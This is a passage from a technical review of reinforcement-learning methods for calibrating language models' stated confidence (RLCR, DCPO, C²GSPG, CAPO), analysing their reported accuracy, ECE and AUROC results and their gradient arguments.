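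*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that GRPO without the division is the same as RLOO apart from a constant factor. So RLCR in effect uses one of the algorithms that gave Bereket and Leskovec well-calibrated forecasts.

### Questions with missing evidence

To learn when to be unsure, a model needs training questions that vary in how likely it is to answer them correctly. Each HotpotQA question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. Damani and colleagues made a version with eight paragraphs per question. A third of the questions kept both key paragraphs, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. The model could therefore judge its chances partly by checking whether the evidence was there.

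In one example, the models had to give the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in *Fugitive in Trieste*, with both key paragraphs missing. The RLVR model simply answered that he was American. The RLCR model reasoned from his appearances in French and Italian films, answered "French", noted that the text did not give his nationality, and stated 40% confidence. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The checker requires an exact match, so it would reject "French", which many people would consider partly right. The model has to account for this strictness when it states its confidence.

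For mathematics, Damani and colleagues selected 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000. They excluded problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more than 70% of the time. They also excluded problems without numerical answers, because errors in checking other kinds of answers could make training unstable.

### Results compared with RLVR

In this table, each cell gives the RLVR result first and the RLCR result second.

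| Model and training questions | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.37, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.28, 0.17 | 0.47, 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | five other sets | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 | 0.49, 0.28 | 0.52, 0.60 |
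| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7%, 61.3% | 0.38, 0.09 | 0.38, 0.24 | 0.51, 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | six other sets | 50.8%, 49.3% | 0.48, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7%, 61.8% | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.36, 0.28 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | six other sets | 65.5%, 65.6% | 0.29, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.71 |

RLCR lowered calibration error and improved both other measures of confidence in all eight comparisons. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports that it reduced calibration error by "up to 90 percent". That matches the first row, which shows by far the largest reduction. In the other rows, the reduction ranges from 36% for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA to 76% for OLMo.

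The ECE of 0.03 in the first row is roughly what a perfectly calibrated model would score on only 1,000 questions, because chance moves the accuracy in each bin away from the true probability. These questions all came with both key paragraphs, unlike most of the training questions. On 500 held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as in training, Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.08 and an accuracy of 44.4% for RLCR, compared with 0.54 and 46.0% for RLVR.

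The Brier scores show how much of the improvement comes from learning an average success rate. The first RLCR model was 62.1% accurate on HotpotQA, and always stating that figure as its confidence would give a Brier score of 0.235. It scored 0.21, so its confidence contained a little information about individual questions. OLMo scored 0.24, no better than if it had always stated its average accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 0.28, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by doing the same. Damani and colleagues don't explain why Qwen3-8B gained less than the other models.

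On the questions with missing paragraphs, the Qwen2.5-7B RLCR model had a Brier score of 0.19, much better than the 0.247 from giving every answer the same confidence. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.69 when the evidence was always present. This makes sense because a missing paragraph is an obvious reason for doubt, while errors made with all the evidence available are harder to detect.

### The reward and the written analysis

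The comparison with RLVR doesn't show whether the new reward or the written analysis caused the improvement. Damani and colleagues separated their effects by testing both HotpotQA models with and without the analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | Average tokens, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
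| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Changing the reward reduces calibration error (ECE) much more than adding the analysis does. With the analysis held constant, changing the reward lowers ECE by 0.28 to 0.31 on HotpotQA and by 0.18 to 0.20 on the other datasets. Adding the analysis lowers it by 0.03 to 0.07. A developer who wants to save compute can leave out the analysis and keep most of the benefit with less than half the tokens.

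This test doesn't show what would happen if the analysis were left out of training, because the RLCR model in the third row wrote one throughout training and omitted it only when tested. The closest evidence comes from the random-draw task, where Damani and colleagues trained an RLCR model without any analysis. That model was still well calibrated, but the task required little reasoning.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analysis contains information about the answer's correctness, since a model might write plausible doubts that are unrelated to the confidence number it then gives. They trained one classifier to predict correctness from RLVR responses, which contain no analysis, and another from RLCR responses with the final confidence number removed. The classifiers were Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the two performed about equally well, but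 at the smaller sizes the classifier trained on RLCR responses was better calibrated and had a lower Brier score. They conclude that a large classifier can find signs of a likely error in the solution itself, while a smaller one benefits when the analysis states them explicitly.

MIT EECS describes the same result as evidence that the analysis contains "real information, not just decoration". That is probably right, but the test can't establish it because the two classifiers were given responses from different models. The analysis can also reveal the confidence that the researchers meant to hide. In the Sernas example, it ends with a remark that confidence in the answer is relatively low, and in one of the published math examples it includes the exact number, 0.6. The smaller classifiers may simply have learned to use such remarks. A better test would use the same RLCR responses twice, once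 with the analysis and once without it.

### A supervised warm-up

After the mathematics run, the model's analyses were often generic. In one published example, five friends watch films in various combinations, and the model has to count the different films. The RLCR model answered 71 instead of 63 because it did not subtract some of the films that several friends had watched together. Its analysis missed this mistake, raised doubts about the wording of the problem instead, and ended with 60% confidence.

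Damani and colleagues tried to improve the analyses with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, check the base model's solutions to 500 problems step by step, without giving a confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the solutions and checks together, then ran RLCR as before. The new model also answered the film problem incorrectly, giving 76, but its analysis identified the faulty step and it gave only 30% confidence.

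On the mathematics tests, this warm-up raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.2%. On the five other datasets, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%, including drops of over 12 points on CommonsenseQA and almost 11 on GPQA.

Damani and colleagues first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget some of what it knew. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the place for the final answer. They added a line to the prompt telling the model not to put arbitrary numbers there if the question had nothing to do with mathematics. Accuracy on the other datasets rose to 49.8%, which recovered most of the loss. (One caption gives 48%, but the table and the text both have 49.8%.)

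They attribute the problem to reinforcement learning on mathematics, where every answer was a number. That can't be the whole explanation, because the RLCR model without a warm-up trained on the same problems and didn't behave this way. The warm-up must have contributed, perhaps by making the model more likely to copy a format.

The prompt change also made the model's confidence slightly worse on those datasets. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21, still below the 0.25 of the model without a warm-up, and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. A random number is easy to recognize as wrong when the question asks for a name, so some of the earlier advantage may have come from giving low confidence to absurd answers.

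### Choosing among several answers

A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model answer the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. If the model also states its confidence, each response can count in proportion to that number. The score of an answer a is then

score(a) = Σ qᵢ, summed over all responses i that give the answer a

and the answer with the highest score wins. Suppose three responses give 41, with confidences of 30, 30 and 20%, and two give 42, with 70 and 60%. An ordinary vote picks 41 by three to two. The weighted vote picks 42, by 1.3 to 0.8. A simpler method takes the single response with the highest confidence, which also gives 42 here.

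Damani and colleagues tested these methods with the RLCR model from the HotpotQA run and averaged the results over HotpotQA and the six other datasets. Accuracy rose with the number of responses for all methods. The confidence-weighted vote did best, ahead of ordinary voting, picking the most confident response, and two methods that used the average likelihood of the text in place of stated confidence.

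They present this as a benefit of calibration, but neither use requires calibrated confidence. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration without changing which answer wins. The methods need the model to be more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the *same* question. AUROC doesn't measure this directly, because most of its pairs come from different questions, and a model could score well just by recognizing hard questions.

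Another experiment suggests that the RLCR model's confidence depends on the particular solution. Damani and colleagues drew 16 complete responses to each question, then compared them with 16 separate analyses of one fixed solution. Confidence varied noticeably more among the complete responses. Weighting votes by confidence would not help an RLVR model that always states 100%, since every response would count equally.

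Repeating only the analysis can also improve the confidence estimate itself. The answer stays fixed, the model writes K analyses with a confidence after each, and the average becomes the final confidence. This lowered the Brier score, but only modestly. Averaging can't do much when the numbers already agree, as a standard identity shows:

average of (qᵢ − c)² = (q̄ − c)² + variance of the qᵢ

Here q̄ is the average confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaging the confidences for an answer lowers the Brier score by exactly their variance, so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives a reduction of only 0.01. Damani and colleagues found only small variation for most questions. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that all the confidences share. If a model gives about 90% in every analysis of a wrong answer, the average is still about 90%.

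### Several answers in one response

Sampling repeatedly is expensive, and a model trained to find the single best answer tends to give the same one each time. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR so that one response contains K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score:

R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) · Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

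With K = 1, this is ordinary RLCR. As the number of answers K grows, the Brier penalty for each answer shrinks relative to its correctness reward, which strengthens the incentive to get hard questions right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, raising an answer's chance of success from 5% to 10% adds about 0.036 to the expected reward for K = 3, compared with 0.0075 under RLCR.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three diagnoses for each patient in DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can be acceptable. They compared it with three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. Their model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 for the three separate responses, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. However, its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the ordinary RLCR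 model.

On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the new model's first answer was right more often (48% against 27%). A version trained to give several answers without confidence estimates reached 49%, so the gain came from training on several answers, not from the calibration reward.

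## Does training confidence at the same time cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether RLCR makes a model less accurate than RLVR does. Damani and colleagues conclude that the calibration term doesn't hurt performance, while Ma and colleagues and Lee and Lee describe a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. Their results differ more in size than in direction. In each comparison below, the researchers trained one copy of a model for correctness alone and another with RLCR, then tested both on the kind of question used in training.

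| Study | Model | Questions | Correctness only | RLCR | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.2 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.4 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.9 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
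| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 1.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 7.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 3.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 51.4% | 48.2% | 3.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 4.5 |
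| Ma and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 3.5 |

(The mathematics and programming scores are simple averages over several test sets.)

RLCR was less accurate all twelve times, so it does seem to reduce accuracy slightly on the training task. The size of the loss evidently depends on the set-up. Lee and Lee found a loss of 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, while Ma and colleagues found a loss of 3.9 points for the same model with different training problems and partly different tests.

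The strongest evidence against RLCR is its score on AIME 2024, where Ma and colleagues report 32.8% for RLCR and 40.0% for GRPO. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems per run. Even averaged over four runs, or 120 answers per model, the difference has a standard deviation of up to 6 points from random sampling of answers alone. A second training run could add more variation. The average across test sets also weights each set equally, so one AIME problem counts about 17 times as much as one of the 500 problems in MATH-500, where RLCR scored 90.2% and GRPO 90.4%.

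The 2-point loss that Lee and Lee found for Qwen2.5-7B also comes mostly from one benchmark, MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 64% to 57%. Accuracy fell from 10% to 7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem, and by 1 point on Big-Math. It stayed the same on a 2023 competition set and rose by 2 points on GSM8K. The 7.4-point loss for the distilled Llama model is harder to dismiss. RLVR raised that model's accuracy by 26 points, while RLCR raised it by only 19.

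Training confidence at the same time does not consistently reduce accuracy on other kinds of question. RLCR was more accurate than RLVR in five of the eight out-of-domain comparisons made by Damani et al. and Lee and Lee. After training on mathematics, for instance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on other subjects fell from 51.4% to 47.2% with RLVR but only to 51.0% with RLCR.

### The cost of asking for a number

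Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the prompt. Ma and colleagues tested their GRPO model with an ordinary prompt and with one that also asked for a confidence after the answer.

| Test set | GRPO | GRPO, asked for a confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
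| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

Asking the models to state their confidence lowered the GRPO model's average accuracy by 3 points and the untrained model's by a similar amount. RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate on average than the GRPO model that had to state a confidence, but more accurate on three of the five sets. Damani and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they had their RLVR model write an analysis of its uncertainty. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63.0% to 62.3%, still 0.2 points above RLCR's.

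The prompt can't account for the whole loss, though. The GRPO model was asked for a confidence only at test time, while the RLCR model was asked for one throughout training and should have adapted to the request. Ma and colleagues also trained a model with their own method, DCPO, using the same kind of prompt, and it averaged 60.8%, 4.3 points higher than RLCR. That gap is therefore better evidence that the combined reward reduces accuracy than either comparison with GRPO.

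Even this comparison depends on how faithfully Ma and colleagues reproduced RLCR. Damani and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with it. If they kept the division for their RLCR run, it would have distorted the reward. They do report that RLCR's stated confidences collapsed towards extreme values, as Bereket and Leskovec also saw when they trained forecasters with the division.

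### Do the two objectives conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that the loss has a deeper cause, a conflict between the gradients of accuracy and calibration. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights improves an objective fastest. For a single question x, let R(y) be 1 if response y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(y) be the confidence attached to that response. Average accuracy and average confidence are then

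Acc = E[R(y)] and Conf = E[φ(y)]

and the calibration objective is −ℓ(Conf, Acc), where ℓ is a penalty that increases as confidence rises further above accuracy. The proof makes two main assumptions. The model is overconfident on this question, so Conf > Acc, and right answers tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so Cov(R, φ) > 0. With g = ∇ log π(y | x), the gradients are

∇Acc = E[(R − Acc) · g]

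∇Calibration = −(∂ℓ/∂Conf) · E[(φ − Conf) · g]

and their inner product is

−(∂ℓ/∂Conf) · Cov(R, φ) < 0

The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. A negative value means the step that improves calibration fastest also reduces accuracy.

Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, with 95% confidence on its right answers and 85% on its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 89%, far above its 40% accuracy. Producing fewer of its most confident responses could lower the average, but those responses are more often right. The covariance between confidence and correctness is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.024. With a squared penalty, (Conf − Acc)², the inner product is −2 × 0.49 × 0.024, or about −0.024.

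This can be true even though honest, accurate answers earn the highest possible RLCR reward. The gradient result describes the direction of one small step from an overconfident starting point, while the theorem of Damani and colleagues describes only where the reward is highest. In the example, the model is right only 40% of the time, so it should lower its confidence now to be calibrated. But if it can learn to answer correctly every time, its confidence at the optimum should be 100%, so the best next step can move its confidence away from where it should end up.

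Accuracy can still rise when the two gradients conflict. In the example, the initial rate of improvement from the accuracy gradient alone is its inner product with itself, which equals the variance of R, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Adding the calibration gradient lowers this rate by a tenth, to about 0.216. A long enough run could make up for the slowdown, but a run of 120 steps might not.

The proof has a more serious limitation. The penalty depends on both confidence and accuracy, but the derivation takes into account only the change in confidence. An overconfident model can also close the gap by becoming more accurate. If the calculation includes this effect, the inner product for the squared penalty becomes

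2(Conf − Acc) · [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

This quantity is never negative for an overconfident model. The covariance equals Var(R) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers, and that difference can't exceed 1. In the example, the quantity is about +0.21, so the two objectives support each other. The proof holds only if one treats the accuracy target as fixed while the model changes.

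RLCR doesn't compare averages in this way at all. It penalizes each response separately, and for the model in the example the Brier penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.85² = 0.72 for a wrong one. Right answers lose less, so the calibration term pushes accuracy up. Its inner product with the accuracy gradient is 0.24 × 0.72, or about +0.17. (All these figures assume, as the covariance formula does, that training can adjust the probability of each response independently, unlike in a real network.)

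When a model states low confidence, the Brier term works against accuracy instead of for it. If the model gives every answer 20% confidence, a right answer loses 0.64 and a wrong one loses 0.04. This is another form of the weak incentive on hard questions, calculated earlier from the reward formula.

Low confidence on hard questions therefore seems to explain RLCR's losses better than overconfidence does. It fits most of the results of Ma and colleagues, where RLCR lost almost nothing on MATH-500 but several points on the AIME problems. MATH-500 is hard for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model, which started at 21.4% and reached 36.3% with GRPO but only 28.8% with RLCR. However, this explanation doesn't account for why Qwen2.5-7B lost 7 points on MATH-500 but none on the harder AMC problems in the tests by Lee and Lee.

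### DCPO: separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which does not apply the calibration reward to the tokens that produce the answer. The model generates eight responses to each question, each with its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1.

The reasoning and answer tokens get the ordinary GRPO advantage, which depends only on correctness. The confidence tokens get an advantage of their own, based on how close the stated confidence q is to a target:

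target = λ · (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) · (1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong)

confidence reward = −|q − target|

The standard setting is λ = 0.5. If two of the eight answers are right, the group's accuracy is 25%, so the target confidence is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 62.5% for the right answers and 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% for the wrong ones. The algorithm normalizes each kind of reward within the group and uses masks to apply it only to the corresponding tokens.

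Using the group's accuracy makes the confidence target less noisy. A single answer with a 60% chance of being right gives a target of either 1 or 0. The average over G answers has the same expected value but only 1/G of the variance. The individual outcome is still useful because it lets the model learn to give its better answers higher confidence.

The masks restore the full RLVR incentive to get hard questions right. They also remove a side effect of RLCR, which can reinforce a wrong answer because the model stated low confidence in it. But the separation is incomplete because both kinds of update change the same weights.

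These are the simple averages for GRPO, RLCR and DCPO, in that order:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4%, 56.5%, 60.8% | 0.248, 0.139, 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4%, 48.2%, 51.5% | 0.287, 0.186, 0.175 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3%, 59.8%, 64.5% | 0.217, 0.140, 0.135 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 14.1%, 10.6%, 14.1% | 0.550, 0.334, 0.315 |

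DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy in all four cases. Compared with RLCR, it was 3 to 5 points more accurate but only slightly better calibrated, with an ECE at most 0.02 lower. The difference in AUROC varied widely. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, AUROC was 0.951 for DCPO and 0.621 for RLCR. On the programming sets, the two were within 0.02 of each other. DCPO needed almost no extra computation, since its responses averaged 1,292 tokens against 1,300 for GRPO.

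Ma and colleagues then varied the target and tried recombining the two rewards. All these results are averages over the five mathematics sets.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (own outcome only) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| λ = 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| λ = 0.5 (standard) | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| λ = 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| λ = 1 (group accuracy only) | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| λ = 0.5, without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

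When the rewards were combined instead of separated, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and the expected calibration error (ECE) doubled to 0.258. The paper takes this as proof that the gradients interfere. But RLCR also combines its rewards, and its ECE was 0.139, so combining them can't be the only reason for the higher error. The absolute-error reward presumably contributed.

The rows for λ unintentionally test whether the masks fully separate confidence from reasoning. If they did, changing the confidence target wouldn't affect accuracy, but accuracy varied from 58.7% to 61.1%. Either confidence training still influences the answers through the shared weights, or accuracy differs by a couple of points between runs by chance. If it is chance, part of DCPO's advantage over RLCR could be chance too, although the advantage appears with three models and on two kinds of task.

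### The confidence that DCPO rewards

Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule. But DCPO's reward is an absolute error, which isn't strictly proper, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question right and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a large group, about a fraction p of the answers will be right. With λ = 0.5, the target is (1 + p)/2 with probability p and p/2 with probability 1 − p. The single number that minimizes the expected absolute error is the median of the targets, which here is the more likely of the two.

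| True chance of being right | Target if right | Target if wrong | Best confidence under DCPO | Best confidence with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 70% | 85% | 35% | 85% | 70% |

When p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21, while stating 85% gives 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15. The reward therefore favours underconfidence on questions the model usually gets wrong and overconfidence on questions it usually gets right. The bias is largest close to p = 0.5, where the best confidence to state is almost 25 percentage points from p. Squared error would remove the bias, because the best confidence to state would then be the average of the targets, which is exactly p.

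A model that could perfectly tell its right answers from its wrong ones would not be calibrated either. At p = 0.3, it would get the highest reward by stating 65% on right answers and 15% on wrong ones, when it should state 100% and 0%. Using a squared error would not fix this, because the problem comes from mixing the group's accuracy into the target.

DCPO's measured calibration is better than this analysis suggests. One possible reason is that its bias lowers confidence on hard questions, where models are usually overconfident, so the two errors partly cancel. The version that used only the group's accuracy has almost no such bias in theory, and its ECE was only 0.038 on MATH-500 but 0.433 on AIME 2025, almost all of it from overconfidence. That result is consistent with this explanation. If the errors do cancel, DCPO's calibration may depend on the difficulty of the test. A version with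 a squared error would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

### C²GSPG: calibrating the probability of the response

Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, reach the opposite conclusion from Ma and colleagues about whether accuracy and calibration conflict. They don't ask the model for a number. Its confidence c in a response is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which doesn't shrink just because a response is long. Training adds a logarithmic score to the usual objective, with a weight β, to move c towards 1 for right responses and towards 0 for wrong ones. In the gradient, each response then has the weight

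(r − m)/(1 − c) + β · (r − c)/(1 − c)

where r is 1 or 0 and m is the group's average reward. (The c in the first term comes from the model before the update.) The part before the plus sign improves accuracy and the part after it improves calibration. For a right response, r − m and r − c are both positive or zero, and for a wrong response both are negative or zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two objectives always work together when rewards are binary.

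The calibration term has most of its effect on confident errors. For example, if half the responses in a group are right and β = 0.1, a right response with a confidence of 0.9 has a weight of 5 + 0.1 = 5.1, and a wrong one has a weight of −5 − 0.9 = −5.9. At a confidence of 0.6, the weights are 1.35 and −1.4.

The results about gradients are compatible because they concern different calibration objectives. Ma and colleagues compare average confidence with a fixed average accuracy, so if the model is overconfident, every confident response becomes less likely, whether it is right or wrong. Liu and colleagues compare each response's confidence with its own outcome, so right responses become more likely. Their method can still produce a conflict if rewards have more than two values. When a response's reward lies between the group's average reward and the model's confidence, the accuracy and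 calibration terms change the response's probability in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues make such cases rarer by pushing rewards towards 0 and 1, and switch off the calibration term in those that remain.

They tested the method on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Over five runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 38% for GRPO and 57% for AR-Lopti, a GRPO variant and the best alternative. ECE was 0.126, compared with 0.497 for GRPO. These gains are large, but it isn't clear how much of the accuracy gain is due to calibration. The method also changes the advantage formula, and all four versions in the ablation keep the calibration term.

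The gains on mathematics, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, were much smaller.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.8% | 0.501 |
| AR-Lopti | 43.8% | 0.478 |
| C²GSPG, β = 0.01 | 44.6% | 0.491 |
| C²GSPG, β = 0.1 | 44.3% | 0.481 |
| C²GSPG, β = 0.5 | 43.4% | 0.464 |

More weight on calibration lowered accuracy, even though the rewards were binary. Liu and colleagues suggest that the calibration term acts like a higher learning rate, so a large β makes the training steps too big. Raising the learning rate without the calibration term would test this explanation. Calibration remained poor at every setting, and AR-Lopti, which has no calibration term, had a lower ECE than C²GSPG at β = 0.1.

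Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with C²GSPG. The model's accuracy on their mathematics sets was 57.6%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO, and its ECE was only slightly lower, at 0.230 compared with 0.248. Both models' confidence came from token probabilities, so the lower accuracy can't be due to a prompt that asks for a confidence number.

### CAPO: training the ranking

Confidence-weighted voting needs only a good ranking of answers to the same question, not calibrated numbers. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give right responses a higher average token probability than wrong responses to the same question. It measures the result with an AUC that compares only answers to the same question.

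Wang and colleagues start from an identity about GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Let s be the average log probability of a response's tokens. To a first approximation, the GRPO update increases the average gap between the s of right responses and the s of wrong ones. A larger average gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking. If one pair has a gap of +2 and another has −0.5, changing the gaps to +4 and −1 doubles the average but leaves the second pair in the wrong order. In their experiments, accuracy rose during GRPO while AUC fell. They call this misalignment inevitable, but they prove only that GRPO doesn't guarantee a better ranking, so a run could still improve it.

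Their method, CAPO, replaces the gap with a logistic loss, which changes little once a pair is clearly in the right order. Apart from a constant factor, the advantage of a right response i is

Aᵢ = Σ 1 / (1 + exp((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ)), summed over all wrong responses j

and a wrong response receives the matching negative terms from all the right ones. The temperature τ sets how quickly the pressure fades as the gap grows.

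Suppose a group has one right response with a geometric mean token probability of 0.80 and two wrong ones with 0.90 and 0.60. GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives the right response an advantage of +0.67 and both wrong ones −0.33. With τ = 0.5, CAPO gives +0.92 to the right response, −0.56 to the wrong one at 0.90 and −0.36 to the wrong one at 0.60. CAPO therefore penalizes the more confident error about 1.5 times as much as the less confident one.

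CAPO also ignores right responses that have very low probability under the original model, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that have very high probability, since their reasoning may be mostly sound. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early or even declined. However, the filter may also remove some of the confident errors that the method is meant to correct.

Wang and colleagues used CAPO to train two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of problems. Accuracy was comparable to that of GRPO or better. On AIME 2025, the smaller model's AUC was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO, and the larger model's was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. When they sampled 16 responses per problem and weighted each answer by its probability, the larger model scored 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO on the two AIME sets combined,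 a difference of about three problems out of 60.

Ranking can apparently improve without reducing accuracy, at least on mathematics. CAPO avoids much of the difficulty because it aims only to rank right responses above wrong ones, which is close to what reinforcement learning already does. The score it uses, the average token probability, isn't an estimate of the chance of being right, and Wang and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether it matches accuracy. A user who wants to know whether an answer has a 60% or a 95% chance of being right would still need a separate step to turn the score into a probability.

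## In what form should the model give its confidence during training?

Nearly all the methods compared so far have the model write its confidence as a number, which it samples like any other text and learns to adjust through a reward. In September 2026, two groups argued that this limits calibration whatever the reward is, because models keep writing the same few numbers and get little feedback on the others.

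### The same few numbers

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026; not the group behind CAPO) examined the confidence that three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, state before any calibration training. They sampled ten responses per question on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same high confidence values as right ones.

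The clustering persists under RLCR. After Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, three confidence values accounted for 68% of the model's responses on mathematics benchmarks. The model was 39 points less accurate on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Their explanation uses the same rule as the earlier toy model of a correctness reward. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes a particular confidence, uᵢ the expected reward for writing it, and J the average reward over all the values the model might write. The gradient changes that value's score at the rate

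πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

so a value that the model rarely writes gets little encouragement, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 98 times out of 100 and 40% the other two times. The expected Brier penalty is 0.54 for the first number and 0.24 for the second. The push towards 40% is 0.02 × 0.30, or about 0.006. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 13 times as large. In a real run it is usually absent altogether, because 85% of groups of eight responses would contain no 40% at all.

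This explains why training is slow to start, but it doesn't mean the model stays stuck. The push toward a better confidence number grows as the model gives that number more often, and a network that learns to give lower confidence for one answer may learn to do the same for similar ones. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run, for example, a very overconfident model became well calibrated.

Wang and colleagues also report mixed evidence. AUROC falls during RLCR in their training curves, and they conclude that the model doesn't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet RLCR raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on their eight mathematics benchmarks. This difference may arise because the training run discarded any question that all eight responses got right or all got wrong. If the curves come from the filtered batches, they leave out the questions on which ranking is easiest.

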